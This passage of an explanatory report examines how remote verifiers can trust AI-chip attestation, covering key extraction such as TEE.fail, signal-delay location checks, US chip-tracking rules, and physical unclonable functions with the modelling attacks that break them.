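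Outsiders cannot easily audit the arrangement. The white paper says Nvidia destroys all copies of the private keys, which implies that copies exist outside the chips for a time, and the verifier has to trust Nvidia that none survive. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the GPU's confidential-computing system, describes that system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Other companies' services can also depend on Nvidia. For example, Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's service for checking and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

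A company renting American chips from an American cloud provider may accept this dependence. A rival state would want more than Nvidia's assurance. It could ask to have observers watch Nvidia load the keys, or it could add its own certificates after an inspection, but neither measure would show that the chip is designed to work as Nvidia claims.

A network tap that the verifier builds itself is an easier case, because the verifier can generate the key inside the tap and record the public half without relying on an outside company. But the tap then sits for years in the prover's building, where the prover has physical access to it.

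Key storage is therefore important, because a private key in fuses is a physical pattern that an attacker with enough time and equipment may be able to read. An attacker who had the key could falsify the device's claims, which is partly why Petrie and Aarne want a protective enclosure around the chip. Some designs avoid storing the key permanently by deriving it from a physical unclonable function when the device needs it. Others erase the key when sensors detect an intrusion.

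Once a key has leaked, the only remedy is to revoke its certificate. The maker adds the certificate to a public list, and verifiers then reject reports that depend on it. Nvidia's checks include a separate nonce in each request for a certificate's status, so an attacker can't replay an answer from before the revocation. But somebody has to discover the leak first. Criminals who sell stolen keys may expose the leak, whereas a covert adversary that extracts a few keys for its own use has a strong reason to hide it. The verifier might notice that a chip's reports were signed during a power cut, or that they contradict each other, but only by comparing attestations with other records.

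Revoking an intermediate certificate would make the verifier reject every chip below it in the chain, including uncompromised ones. The chips would still compute, but the verifier would no longer have reason to believe their reports, and the prover would have a large stock of working hardware that nobody could identify remotely.

### TEE.fail and the limits that vendors set

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that researchers obtained a genuine attestation key in 2025 using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. The title refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in which confidential computing runs programs.

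The key came from an Intel server processor, not a GPU. This still matters for GPUs because the H100's confidential mode works only alongside a processor with such protections, and a verifier normally wants evidence about both. The processor's security status was up to date, so checking for missed updates would not have exposed the problem. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. A state could have afforded that too, but the lower figure undermines the argument that only a few specialised laboratories could carry out the attack.

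Intel's response of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains the company's position that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues. Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required direct access to the hardware and could expose attestation keys. Intel said it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

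The vendors' position makes sense for the product they sell. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other customers, hackers who take over the cloud company's software, and a curious administrator. It expects the cloud company to keep strangers away from the machines. Similarly, Nvidia's list of threats for the H100 includes software attacks, attempts to reinstall old software, and "basic" physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

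In verification, the party under suspicion controls physical access to the building. Vendors reasonably rely on the building's guards to prevent some attacks, but a verifier has to worry about those attacks first, unless some of the guards work for the verifier.

No update has fixed the weakness in processors already in use. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the relevant hardware with an update, and the researchers expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future. Intel says an optional mode on two newer processor families gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Most other responses since then have been attempts to establish whose building the machine is in.

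### Lists of machines in secure buildings

Several such schemes come from the cryptocurrency business, where strangers often run the servers and users rely on attestation to guard against cheating. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes binding an attestation to evidence from the data centre's own hardware, since an ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the scheme combines two roots of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and one from the data-centre operator. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and runs services on servers that use attestation, employs several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers.

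Intel has announced a comparable feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an owner show that it controls a particular machine. Google has opened a public registry for its cloud. According to Flashbots, each Intel platform has a unique number that appears in the certificate accompanying its attestation, and anyone can look up in the registry whether that number belongs to one of Google's machines.

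According to *Proof of Cloud*, a description by the vendor iExec, members of the Proof of Cloud alliance visit a data centre, confirm that a machine is there and record its hardware number in a public registry. Several independent members have to approve each entry.

These lists make a stolen key less useful to an outsider. A server in someone's garage is on no list, so its key is of little use, and anyone who wants the key of a listed server has to get past Google's guards. The lists protect much less against the building's owner. Rezabek (2026) observes that checks tied to one provider work when the verifier has a contract with that provider, but do not carry over to other clouds and fail where the parties are independent and distrust each other. If Google were the prover in an international agreement, the verifier would be relying on a registry kept by the prover.

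The alliance's method is easier to adapt. A team from both sides could disconnect a server, challenge its chips, and put their public keys on a list that both governments sign. The verifier could then trace a later signature with the same key to a chip that inspectors had seen in a known rack. That link holds only while the chip stays in the rack and the key stays in the chip. Inspections every few months cannot ensure either, so the verifier would still depend on cameras, guards and a way to detect whether someone has opened the server.

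### Estimating location from signal delay

A remote verifier can limit the relay problem by timing the reply. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip responds with its authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick response means the chip is near the server. Researchers have demonstrated the technique with H100s.

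If *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to whatever holds the key satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and the signed reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so it covers 2,400 km in that time. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 1,200 km from Singapore. Sanya, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip could not have been there when it replied.

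In ordinary glass fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the bound to 800 km. A careful verifier uses the larger figure, because the prover may have a radio link or another connection faster than fibre.

The reply time sets only a maximum distance to the chip. A prover can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore doesn't establish where the chip is, and a chip that is in its claimed location may fail the test if the network is congested. Landmarks in several cities narrow the possible area, since the chip must lie within the circle around each one.

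Computing time also loosens the distance bound. Each millisecond adds 150 km, so a chip that took 100 milliseconds to produce its signature could be up to 15,000 km away, which rules out few locations. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a prover with faster hardware could then be farther away than the calculated bound. A better protocol does the slow cryptography before or after the timed part and times only a short exchange that depends on the same secret.

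Network delay can show which region a chip is in, but not which rack. Light travels 150 metres and back in a millionth of a second, and ordinary network equipment makes the delay vary by more than that. For export controls, locating a chip within a 1,000 km circle may be enough to establish that it is not in China. But a verifier checking a declared data centre also needs to know that the chip isn't in an undeclared building across the street.

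The timing test locates the device that answers with the key, which may not be the original chip. If someone has extracted the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer promptly while the GPU works in Shenzhen. Timing therefore protects against relays from far away, but it still depends on the key being stored securely.

### Chip-location rules in the United States

Nvidia has begun to use location checks commercially. When it first described its fleet-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, installation was optional for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The requirement is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for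 audits by the US Department of Commerce.

The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large data centre holds. A program on the customer's server collects data from the chips, and Nvidia's service checks their attestations daily or on demand. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but the software can monitor H100s in other ways. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system estimates location from server data and communication delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia will continue to send people to customers' sites, but has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what the penalties are.

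Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

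On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the act in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The act was not yet law on 4 December because Congress still had to pass the defence package, which it has done every year for half a century.

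The bill as introduced left the technique open. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a clause that requires location verification by whatever methods are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, the requirement would be due around June 2027.

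## How physical unclonable functions identify a device

A signing key is only a number, so anyone who reads it out of a chip can copy it. Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are meant to remove this weakness by identifying a device from small manufacturing flaws that nobody, including the factory, knows how to reproduce.

Chips of the same design always differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. Some transistors switch on at a slightly lower voltage than their neighbours, and some wires carry signals slightly more slowly. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) puts the random part of the variation in these delays at 5% or more. Digital circuits tolerate such differences, so the chips all work. A physical unclonable function (PUF) makes the differences measurable. The person checking it applies an input, called the challenge, and the PUF returns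 an output, called the response. A second PUF of the same design from the same factory returns a different response to the same challenge.

Gassend and colleagues define a PUF as a function that maps challenges to responses, that a physical device embodies, and that has two properties:

- It is easy to evaluate, meaning that the device produces a response quickly.
- It is hard to characterise. Suppose an attacker has had the device for a while, has made any feasible number of measurements and has then given it back. The attacker should still know almost nothing about the response to a randomly chosen challenge.

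A PUF is called "manufacturer resistant" if even its maker cannot produce two identical ones. This property matters most to a verifier that has no reason to trust the chip factory. A PUF could lose it as measuring or manufacturing equipment improves.

### Scattered light

The idea of a physical unclonable function came from arms control, before the term existed. *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder*, by Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar, describes a Cold War proposal by a researcher named Bauder to spray a thin layer of light-scattering particles onto nuclear missiles. An inspector would light the layer from several angles and photograph the resulting patterns, then repeat the photographs on a later visit to confirm that the missile was the same one. Presumably, the owner could not make a second layer like it, however long it studied the first. But the inspector had to be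 there with trusted equipment, because an owner allowed to send in the pictures could send the old ones.

Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at MIT removed that restriction in 2002 with what they called physical one-way functions. Each was a piece of clear epoxy, 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres, containing small glass spheres. The materials cost about one cent. Laser light bounces from sphere to sphere, interferes with itself, and leaves a pattern of bright and dark speckles on a camera. The challenge is the position and angle of the beam, and the response is the speckle pattern, which software reduces to 2,400 bits.

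Moving the beam by 60 micrometres, or turning the token by a tenth of a degree, produces an unrelated pattern. One token therefore has more than 20 billion distinguishable challenges, too many for an attacker to photograph all the patterns. An inspector can secretly record the patterns for a few hundred challenges and later request one of them remotely. The tokens were also sensitive to damage. When Pappu's group drilled a hole half a millimetre wide and a millimetre deep in a token, 46% of the bits changed, almost as many as if they had swapped in a different token.

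The design's main weakness is the equipment needed to read it. Rührmair and colleagues knew of no successful attack on optical PUFs when they wrote, but they describe this equipment as relatively large and warn that readings from different machines may not agree. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection*, replaced the camera with a single light detector that records how the brightness fluctuates as the laser challenge changes. They estimate that longer keys and less noise can reduce the chance of accepting a fake to the order of 10⁻²⁸. Most of the team works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

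### Racing signals

Gassend and colleagues put the PUF inside an ordinary chip, along with the circuit that measures it. They loaded the same circuit into each of their field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips the buyer can configure after manufacture. The circuit was a loop that oscillates at a speed set by the delays of its parts. The speeds differed by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million between chips, but by only about 30 between repeated measurements of one chip.

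Warming a chip from 25 to 50 °C changed the speed of a loop by 50,000 parts per million, which was more than the difference between chips. Gassend and colleagues therefore measured two loops on the same chip and took the ratio. Because heat slows both loops by nearly the same proportion, this reduced the effect of the warming to 100 parts per million. From these figures, they calculated that ten loops could distinguish about 10 billion chips. This is a long extrapolation, since their published histograms compare four chips.

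The arbiter PUF, which also came from MIT, uses comparison more directly. Yu and Devadas, in *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*, describe a version with 64 stages:

1. An electrical signal starts down two paths, an upper and a lower one, at the same moment.
2. At each stage, one bit of the challenge sets a switch. The signals either stay on their own paths or swap.
3. After the last stage, a small circuit called the arbiter detects which signal arrived first and outputs a 1 or a 0.

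The designers lay out the two paths symmetrically, so that only manufacturing variation decides the race. Sixty-four switches allow 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different challenges. Each race yields one bit, so the device expands one starting challenge into a series of challenges and joins the resulting bits.

However, the responses to all those challenges depend on the delays of the same 64 stages, so software trained on enough of them can predict the rest. To make this harder, designers combine the outputs of several arbiters into one bit.

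### Start-up values of memory

The PUF that needs the least extra hardware is static random-access memory (SRAM), which most processors already contain. An SRAM cell consists mainly of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The output of each inverter is the input of the other, so the pair holds one of two stable states while the power is on.

Synopsys' *SRAM PUF* explains that an SRAM cell's value at power-on, before anything is written to it, depends on which transistor starts conducting first. That depends on tiny random differences in the voltages at which the transistors switch on. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, but nobody can say in advance which value a given cell will take. A few cells are so evenly balanced that electrical noise determines their value.

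Two kilobytes of SRAM give a fingerprint of 16,384 bits. The challenge is the address of the cells to read. The chip has to read them straight after power-on, before any software overwrites them, so an outsider can't take this fingerprint from a finished chip unless the manufacturer has provided a way.

### Weak and strong PUFs

A weak PUF has one or very few challenge-response pairs. SRAM is the usual example. The device keeps the response secret and derives a cryptographic key from it, which it can use like any other key. A strong PUF has so many pairs that nobody could record them all, and anyone holding the device may query it freely. The device can prove its identity directly by giving the right response to a challenge that an eavesdropper has never seen. The optical token and the arbiter PUF are meant to be strong PUFs.

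The name "weak" is misleading, because it refers to the number of challenges and not to the level of security. An international standard now calls weak PUFs "confined" and strong PUFs "extensive". A weak PUF never reveals its response, so an attacker outside the chip has less to learn from, while a strong PUF has to withstand attackers who have seen thousands of its responses. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025) surveys 222 papers on predicting or manipulating PUF responses and describes an arms race between designers and attackers.

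### Enrolment and authentication

A fingerprint is useful only if the verifier has an earlier one to compare it with. Enrolment is the first measurement of a PUF, stored for later comparison. For a network tap with a strong PUF, the whole procedure might run as follows:

1. The verifier builds the tap at home, applies several thousand random challenges and stores the responses in a secret database.
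2. The tap travels to the prover's data centre and goes into a rack.
3. To check it, the verifier picks a challenge from the database that it has never used and sends it to the tap.
4. The tap measures its PUF and returns the response.
5. The verifier counts the bits that differ from the stored response and accepts the tap if there are few enough.
6. The verifier never uses that pair again, because the prover may have recorded it.

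A daily check for five years would use up 1,825 challenge-response pairs per tap. At 40 bytes per pair, the database for a thousand taps would take up 73 megabytes, which is easy to store. But the database has to stay secret, because a prover with a copy could give the correct responses for any tap without having the tap itself.

Collecting so many pairs is tedious for commercial systems with millions of items, so Yu and Devadas describe a shortcut. During enrolment, the owner reads each arbiter's output before the chip combines them, and fits a mathematical model of the delays. The server keeps the model and can calculate the right response to any challenge. The chip then permanently disables the separate readings, so that an attacker sees only the combined output, which is harder to model. The drawback is that anyone who steals the server's model can calculate every future response.

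With a weak PUF, the verifier enrols a public key instead. The device derives a private key from its fingerprint, and the verifier signs a certificate for the matching public key, much as Nvidia does for the keys it burns into fuses.

Neither kind of enrolment can show that the device being enrolled is genuine. If someone swaps the tap before step 1, the verifier will enrol the substitute and keep accepting it. Like signing keys, PUFs are also vulnerable to relay attacks. Gassend and colleagues concede that a correct response from a smart card does not guarantee that the reader is communicating directly with the original card.

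### How different two readings are

A PUF measurement is never exactly repeatable, so the verifier has to decide how many wrong bits to tolerate. The standard measure is the fractional Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two bit strings differ, divided by their length. If a 256-bit response differs from the stored one in 20 places, the distance is 20/256, or about 8%.

The distance between repeated readings of one device should be close to zero. The distance between different devices' responses to the same challenge should be close to 50%, because two unrelated random bits agree half the time. If that distance were 100%, anyone could work out one device's response by reversing every bit of another's. Researchers often report these figures as "reliability", which is 100% minus the average distance between readings of one device, and "uniqueness", which is the average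 distance between devices.

In *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, Schrijen and van der Leest compared repeated readings of the same device, and readings of different devices, for seven types of memory. They worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells PUF technology. At 20 °C, readings of the same device differed on average in 2.8% to 4.8% of their bits, depending on the type. Cold and heat made the memories noisier. The worst reading at −40 °C differed from the reference in 19.6% of its bits, and the worst at 80 °C in 20.5%. Changing the supply voltage by 10% had almost no effect. Readings of different devices differed on average in at least 48.6% of their bits for five of the types. The averages were 46.7% and 45.1% for the two memories from one 130-nanometre chip, so those fingerprints partly resembled one another.

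### A worked example

Suppose a response has 256 independent bits, each with an 8% chance of being wrong when the device is genuine. The verifier accepts the device if at most 64 bits differ. A genuine device will differ in about 20 bits on average and an unrelated device in about 128, both far from the limit of 64.

The verifier can go wrong by rejecting a genuine device, which happens if 65 or more bits differ. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

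P(false rejection) = Σ (from *k* = 65 to 256) C(256, *k*) × 0.08^*k* × 0.92^(256−*k*) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 256 bits are wrong. The opposite error is to accept an unrelated device, each of whose bits matches by chance half the time:

P(false acceptance) = Σ (from *k* = 0 to 64) C(256, *k*) × 0.5²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

If a verifier checked 100,000 devices every day for ten years, or 365 million checks in total, the probability of rejecting even one genuine device by chance would be less than one in ten million.

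These numbers hold only if the assumptions do. If the noise rises to 20.5%, the highest level that Schrijen and van der Leest measured, the same rule rejects 3.4% of genuine devices. Raising the limit from 64 to 80 bits cuts this rate to about 2 in 100,000, but raises the chance of accepting an unrelated device to about one in a billion. A verifier could also use longer responses, or measure the temperature and allow for it.

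It matters even more that the formula counts only independent bits. Pappu's group found that their 2,400-bit responses varied only as much as 233 independent bits would, because neighbouring parts of a speckle picture resemble each other. Putting 2,400 into the formula would give error rates that are far too small. The false-acceptance figure also covers only devices that match by accident, not imitations built by an attacker who has studied the original.

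### From a noisy reading to a stable key

A verifier comparing two responses can tolerate 20 wrong bits, but cryptographic keys must be exact, because a signing key with even one wrong bit produces useless signatures. A device that derives its key from a PUF therefore needs a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that produces exactly the same key from readings that differ slightly. The extractor relies on helper data, which the device computes at enrolment and stores openly.

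In a simplified example, a device stores one key bit, a 1, using five SRAM cells that start up as 01101.

1. At enrolment, the device writes the key bit five times: 11111.
2. It compares this with the cells, writing 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they agree. The result, 10010, is the helper data.
3. Later, the device powers up again, and one cell has flipped, so that the reading is 01001.
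4. The device compares the new reading with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011.
5. Most of these bits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

This works as long as no more than two of the five cells flip. With 8% noise, three or more will flip about 0.45% of the time. A 128-bit key needs all 128 groups to be correct, and at least one would fail in 44% of start-ups. Using 15 cells per key bit reduces the failure rate to about one start-up in 1,200 but requires 1,920 cells. Practical designs use more efficient error-correcting codes, and Schrijen and van der Leest sized theirs for the noisiest memory they had tested.

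Anyone may read the helper data, which reveal part of the fingerprint. In the toy example, someone who sees 10010 knows that the cells must have started up as either 01101, if the key bit is 1, or 10010, if it is 0. The helper data therefore reveal four of the five bits of the fingerprint, but nothing about the key bit, provided that both start-up patterns are equally likely.

Sometimes ones and zeros aren't equally likely. One of the memories that Schrijen and van der Leest tested started up with as many as 65% ones when hot. If that were its normal bias, the pattern with three ones would be more likely than the pattern with two, and an attacker who guessed that the key bit was 1 would be right 65% of the time. To guard against such leaks, a fuzzy extractor collects extra bits and compresses them into a shorter key, a step called privacy amplification. A more biased memory needs more cells.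 Yu and Devadas consider the problem of leaking helper data solved well enough for commercial products.

### Advantages over a stored key

The clearest advantage is resistance to copying. An attacker who borrows a smart card with a stored key can extract the key and duplicate the card. Gassend and colleagues point out that with an ideal PUF, the owner could lend the card to an untrustworthy friend, get it back and go on using it. This would make a gap in the chain of custody less serious for a verifier. If a tap spent a night in the prover's hands, a correct response would show that the original PUF was still there, but the verifier would still have to check whether the prover had altered the rest of the tap.

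A PUF also reduces the need to trust the manufacturer to destroy its copies of the keys. No one creates a PUF's fingerprint, so the manufacturer has no master list from which to make a second chip with the same fingerprint. But this protects only against a physical copy. A manufacturer could secretly measure the PUF before delivery, record its responses or the key it produces, and program an ordinary computer to return them. The protection is strongest when the verifier itself enrols the device and nobody else has had the chance to measure it.

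Rührmair and colleagues list three advantages usually claimed for weak PUFs, and qualify most of them. The key exists only while the chip has power, which makes it harder to read than a permanently stored one, but an attacker who captures it during that time has the whole secret. Tampering with the device may alter the fingerprint and so destroy the key, though how reliably this happens depends on the design. The chip also doesn't need special memory for secrets, which saves money, but it still needs somewhere to store the helper data.

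Like a signing key, a PUF is much harder to copy than a printed serial number or barcode. Yu and Devadas point out that a server that receives two scans of the same number cannot tell which came from the genuine product and has to treat both as suspect. A PUF avoids this problem without a cryptographic circuit or a protected key, which makes it attractive for cheap goods.

### PUFs in commercial use

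Companies have sold PUFs for more than a decade, mostly to store keys. Yu and Devadas report that Xilinx built one into a processor chip, which uses the PUF's key to load its firmware securely at startup. Altera and Microsemi have put PUFs into programmable chips, and NXP has put one into a smart-card chip. Programmable chips are well suited to building network taps in small numbers, so a verifier could probably buy a suitable chip with a PUF instead of designing one.

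Direct authentication has had a narrower market. Verayo, the company where Yu worked, made tags with strong PUFs that a shopper can check with a phone. The phone's radio field powers the tag, an app relays a challenge, and a server checks the response. These products protect against counterfeiters, who need to make fakes cheaply and in large numbers. A state that wants to replace one tap can spend far more on a single copy than any counterfeiter could, so commercial success is weak evidence that PUFs would withstand such an attack.

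### RAPTOR and optical tags for chips

Some devices that a verifier needs to identify contain no electronics. The optical splitter on a tap's output, for example, cannot sign a message or respond to an electrical challenge. An inspector could still recognise it by a random pattern attached to its surface, as Bauder proposed for missiles.

Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, studied such patterns for computer chips. They let a drop of liquid containing gold particles 75 nanometres across dry on silicon, which left the particles in random positions. From a microscope image, software finds the position and apparent size of each particle and calculates the distance between every pair. These distances are the fingerprint, and they stay the same if the inspector shifts or rotates the tag under the microscope.

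The hard part is telling ordinary wear from tampering. Heat and abrasion move the particles slightly, while tearing the tag moves them more systematically. A skilled forger could then fill the tear with new particles so that the average distance looks normal again. Wilson and colleagues trained a neural network, RAPTOR, to distinguish wear from tampering. It takes the 56 largest particles in each picture, uses their sizes to match particles before and after the damage, then compares the distances.

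RAPTOR classified 97.6% of cases correctly. The best of three conventional formulas for comparing patterns classified 91.2% correctly, and the other two scored 58.2% and 54.9%, hardly better than chance. Checking 1,000 patterns took 80 milliseconds on a graphics processor, after 27 milliseconds to separate the particles from the background and 250 milliseconds to locate them.

Wilson and colleagues simulated all the tampering in the test, generating the particle positions, wear, tears and refilling in software. They trained the program that finds particles on 10,000 artificial pictures, assembled from about 2,400 particles in 40 real photographs. The 97.6% is the highest accuracy RAPTOR reached during validation, and the paper doesn't report missed tampering and false alarms separately. The team says the method needs more work on materials before it can handle unforeseen kinds of damage.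 Purdue Research Foundation's *ML Assisted Authentication via Tampered Optical Responses* already offers the technology for licensing.

If a 2.4% error rate applied equally to untouched tags, inspecting 10,000 untampered devices would raise about 240 false alarms, and inspectors would have to examine each of those devices some other way.

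## Where physical unclonable functions fall short

A verifier has to judge whether PUFs are secure against a prover that keeps the device for years and controls its temperature and power supply. If the verifier buys parts on the open market, the prover's factories may even have made the chip.

### Why software can predict an arbiter PUF

In a 64-stage arbiter PUF, just 64 delay differences determine every answer. Let *wᵢ* be the difference in delay between the two paths at stage *i*. Write each challenge bit *cᵢ* as +1 if the signals stay on their own paths and −1 if they swap. Every later swap turns a lead for one signal into a lead for the other, so what matters for stage *i* is whether the number of swaps from that stage onwards is even or odd. A transformed bit records this:

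*xᵢ* = *cᵢ* × *cᵢ₊₁* × … × *c_N*.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response of a PUF with *N* stages as

*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_N x_N*).

The sum is one signal's total lead over the other at the arbiter, and its sign shows which arrived first. An attacker who has seen a challenge can calculate every *x*, so only the weights *w* are unknown. Each observed response rules out some combinations of weights. After a few thousand responses, the remaining combinations predict the same response to nearly every challenge.

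A PUF with three stages is enough to show the effect. Suppose the attacker has seen three responses, all +1, which means that

- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ > 0
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₃ > 0
- *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ > 0

and wants to predict the sign of *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *w*₃. Adding the second and third lines gives 2*w*₁ > 0, so *w*₁ must be positive and +1 is the better guess. It is right a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who has seen nothing.

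Rührmair and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling attacks on physical unclonable functions*, used machine learning to predict the responses of arbiter PUFs of any size, and of ring-oscillator PUFs, which compare the speeds of oscillating loops. Their attacks also worked, up to a certain size, on two strengthened versions of the arbiter design. An XOR arbiter PUF combines several arbiters' outputs into one bit, and a feed-forward PUF uses the result of an early race to set a later switch.

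In *PUFs*, a 2012 study of real chips, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues objected that such attacks had worked only on simulated data. Researchers have since tried the attacks on more than four million responses measured on real chips, with about the same success.

The table shows how many one-bit responses two sets of published attacks needed to predict new responses with more than 90% accuracy, using figures compiled by Fei and colleagues. The last column converts each figure into a number of daily checks of a network tap, assuming that each check reveals 256 bits and that the prover can work out the challenge that produced each bit.

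| Design | Responses needed | Daily checks that reveal as many |
|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages | 2,000 | About a week |
| XOR of 2 arbiters | 8,000 to 10,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| XOR of 4 arbiters | 30,000 to 80,000 | 4 to 10 months |
| XOR of 6 arbiters | 800,000 to 2 million | 9 to 21 years |
| XOR of 7 arbiters | 2.4 million to 20 million | 26 to 214 years |
| Simplest feed-forward design | 20,000 to 40,000 | 3 to 5 months |

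The longer times give little protection, because a prover with the tap in its own building can query it without waiting for the verifier's checks, unless something in the chip prevents this. At a million challenges a second, collecting 20 million responses would take 20 seconds.

### Hardened designs and their failures

Adding arbiters sharply increases the number of responses an attacker needs. According to Georg Becker, a hardware-security researcher, one standard attack needed 12,000 responses for four arbiters, 90,000 for five and 750,000 for six. The attack worked in just over a quarter of attempts, but an attacker can repeat it.

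Unfortunately, each extra arbiter also makes the PUF noisier. If each arbiter gives the wrong bit with probability *p*, the combined bit from *n* arbiters is wrong whenever an odd number of them err:

P(wrong) = (1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) / 2.

With 5% noise per arbiter, a six-arbiter PUF gives the wrong bit 23% of the time, and a ten-arbiter PUF 33% of the time. A verifier that tolerates up to 64 wrong bits out of 256 would reject a genuine six-arbiter PUF in about one check in four.

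The noise helps attackers too. If the response to a repeated challenge keeps changing, the race must have been close, which gives the attacker information about the delays. In 2015 Becker presented an attack on XOR arbiter PUFs that uses this information. He also built a software clone of a commercial PUF tag, and the tag's test software accepted it as genuine.

Other designs lasted a few years before attacks broke them. In 2018, researchers proposed the interpose PUF, which feeds one PUF's output into another's challenge. An attack defeated it in 2020. A mixed feed-forward design from 2020 lasted until 2024. Ferens and colleagues point out that most new designs extend the arbiter PUF and inherit its weakness. Designers usually test them against existing attacks, many of which fail at first because they don't fit the new structure.

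Standard quality scores are a poor indication of whether an attacker will be able to predict a design's responses. A design can have good uniqueness and pass randomness tests shortly before someone learns to predict it. The scores measure whether responses look random to someone who doesn't know the design, but attackers usually know it.

### Attempts to state a security bound

Fei and colleagues try to measure how predictable a design is without choosing a particular attack. They simulate at least a million PUFs with random delays and group those that give identical responses to the challenges an attacker has seen. The attacker can't tell the members of a group apart, so its best guess for a new challenge is whatever most of them answer. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of guessing correctly and a coin toss:

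advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|.

Once even one response is known, the answers to other challenges are biased. The bias is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for a 64-stage arbiter PUF and 0.02 to 0.04 for a feed-forward design. Lengthening the chain beyond about 32 stages reduces the bias little, as does combining more than five arbiters. The method also finds a bias in the configurable tristate PUF, a recent design that no published attack has defeated. Fei and colleagues conclude that this design is insecure and that attackers haven't found the right model yet.

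That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A small bias proves that responses leak information, but extracting enough of it might still take an impractical amount of computing. The method also becomes hard to apply to attackers who have seen many responses. Real attacks use thousands of responses, but just twenty response bits can form about a million patterns, so a million simulated devices would leave only about one device per pattern. The method also simulates ideal PUFs and assumes the attacker never has physical access. A verifier can use it to reject weak designs early, but not to certify a strong one.

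Ferens and colleagues found no work that combined a formal proof of resistance to modelling with a practical device. They also doubt that anyone can build a strong PUF with entirely unrelated responses, because a limited number of components can't supply unlimited randomness.

Defenders can instead limit what the attacker sees, either by restricting queries to the chip after enrolment (a lockdown) or by hashing or encrypting the responses before they leave the chip. Both add ordinary circuits that the prover can attack, and Ferens and colleagues note that such additions have introduced vulnerabilities before. A tap with room for a cryptographic circuit could also just sign its messages, so a strong PUF would offer few advantages.

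### Reading and copying the physical structure

A weak PUF such as SRAM largely avoids modelling attacks because its raw response never has to leave the chip. But the whole secret is small (8 kilobytes for each SRAM PUF in the chips that Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested), and anyone who obtains it can replace the PUF with a look-up table. Hashing the output may not protect the secret. According to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025), an attacker who controls the challenges could reconstruct the full response from hashes that don't include a nonce.

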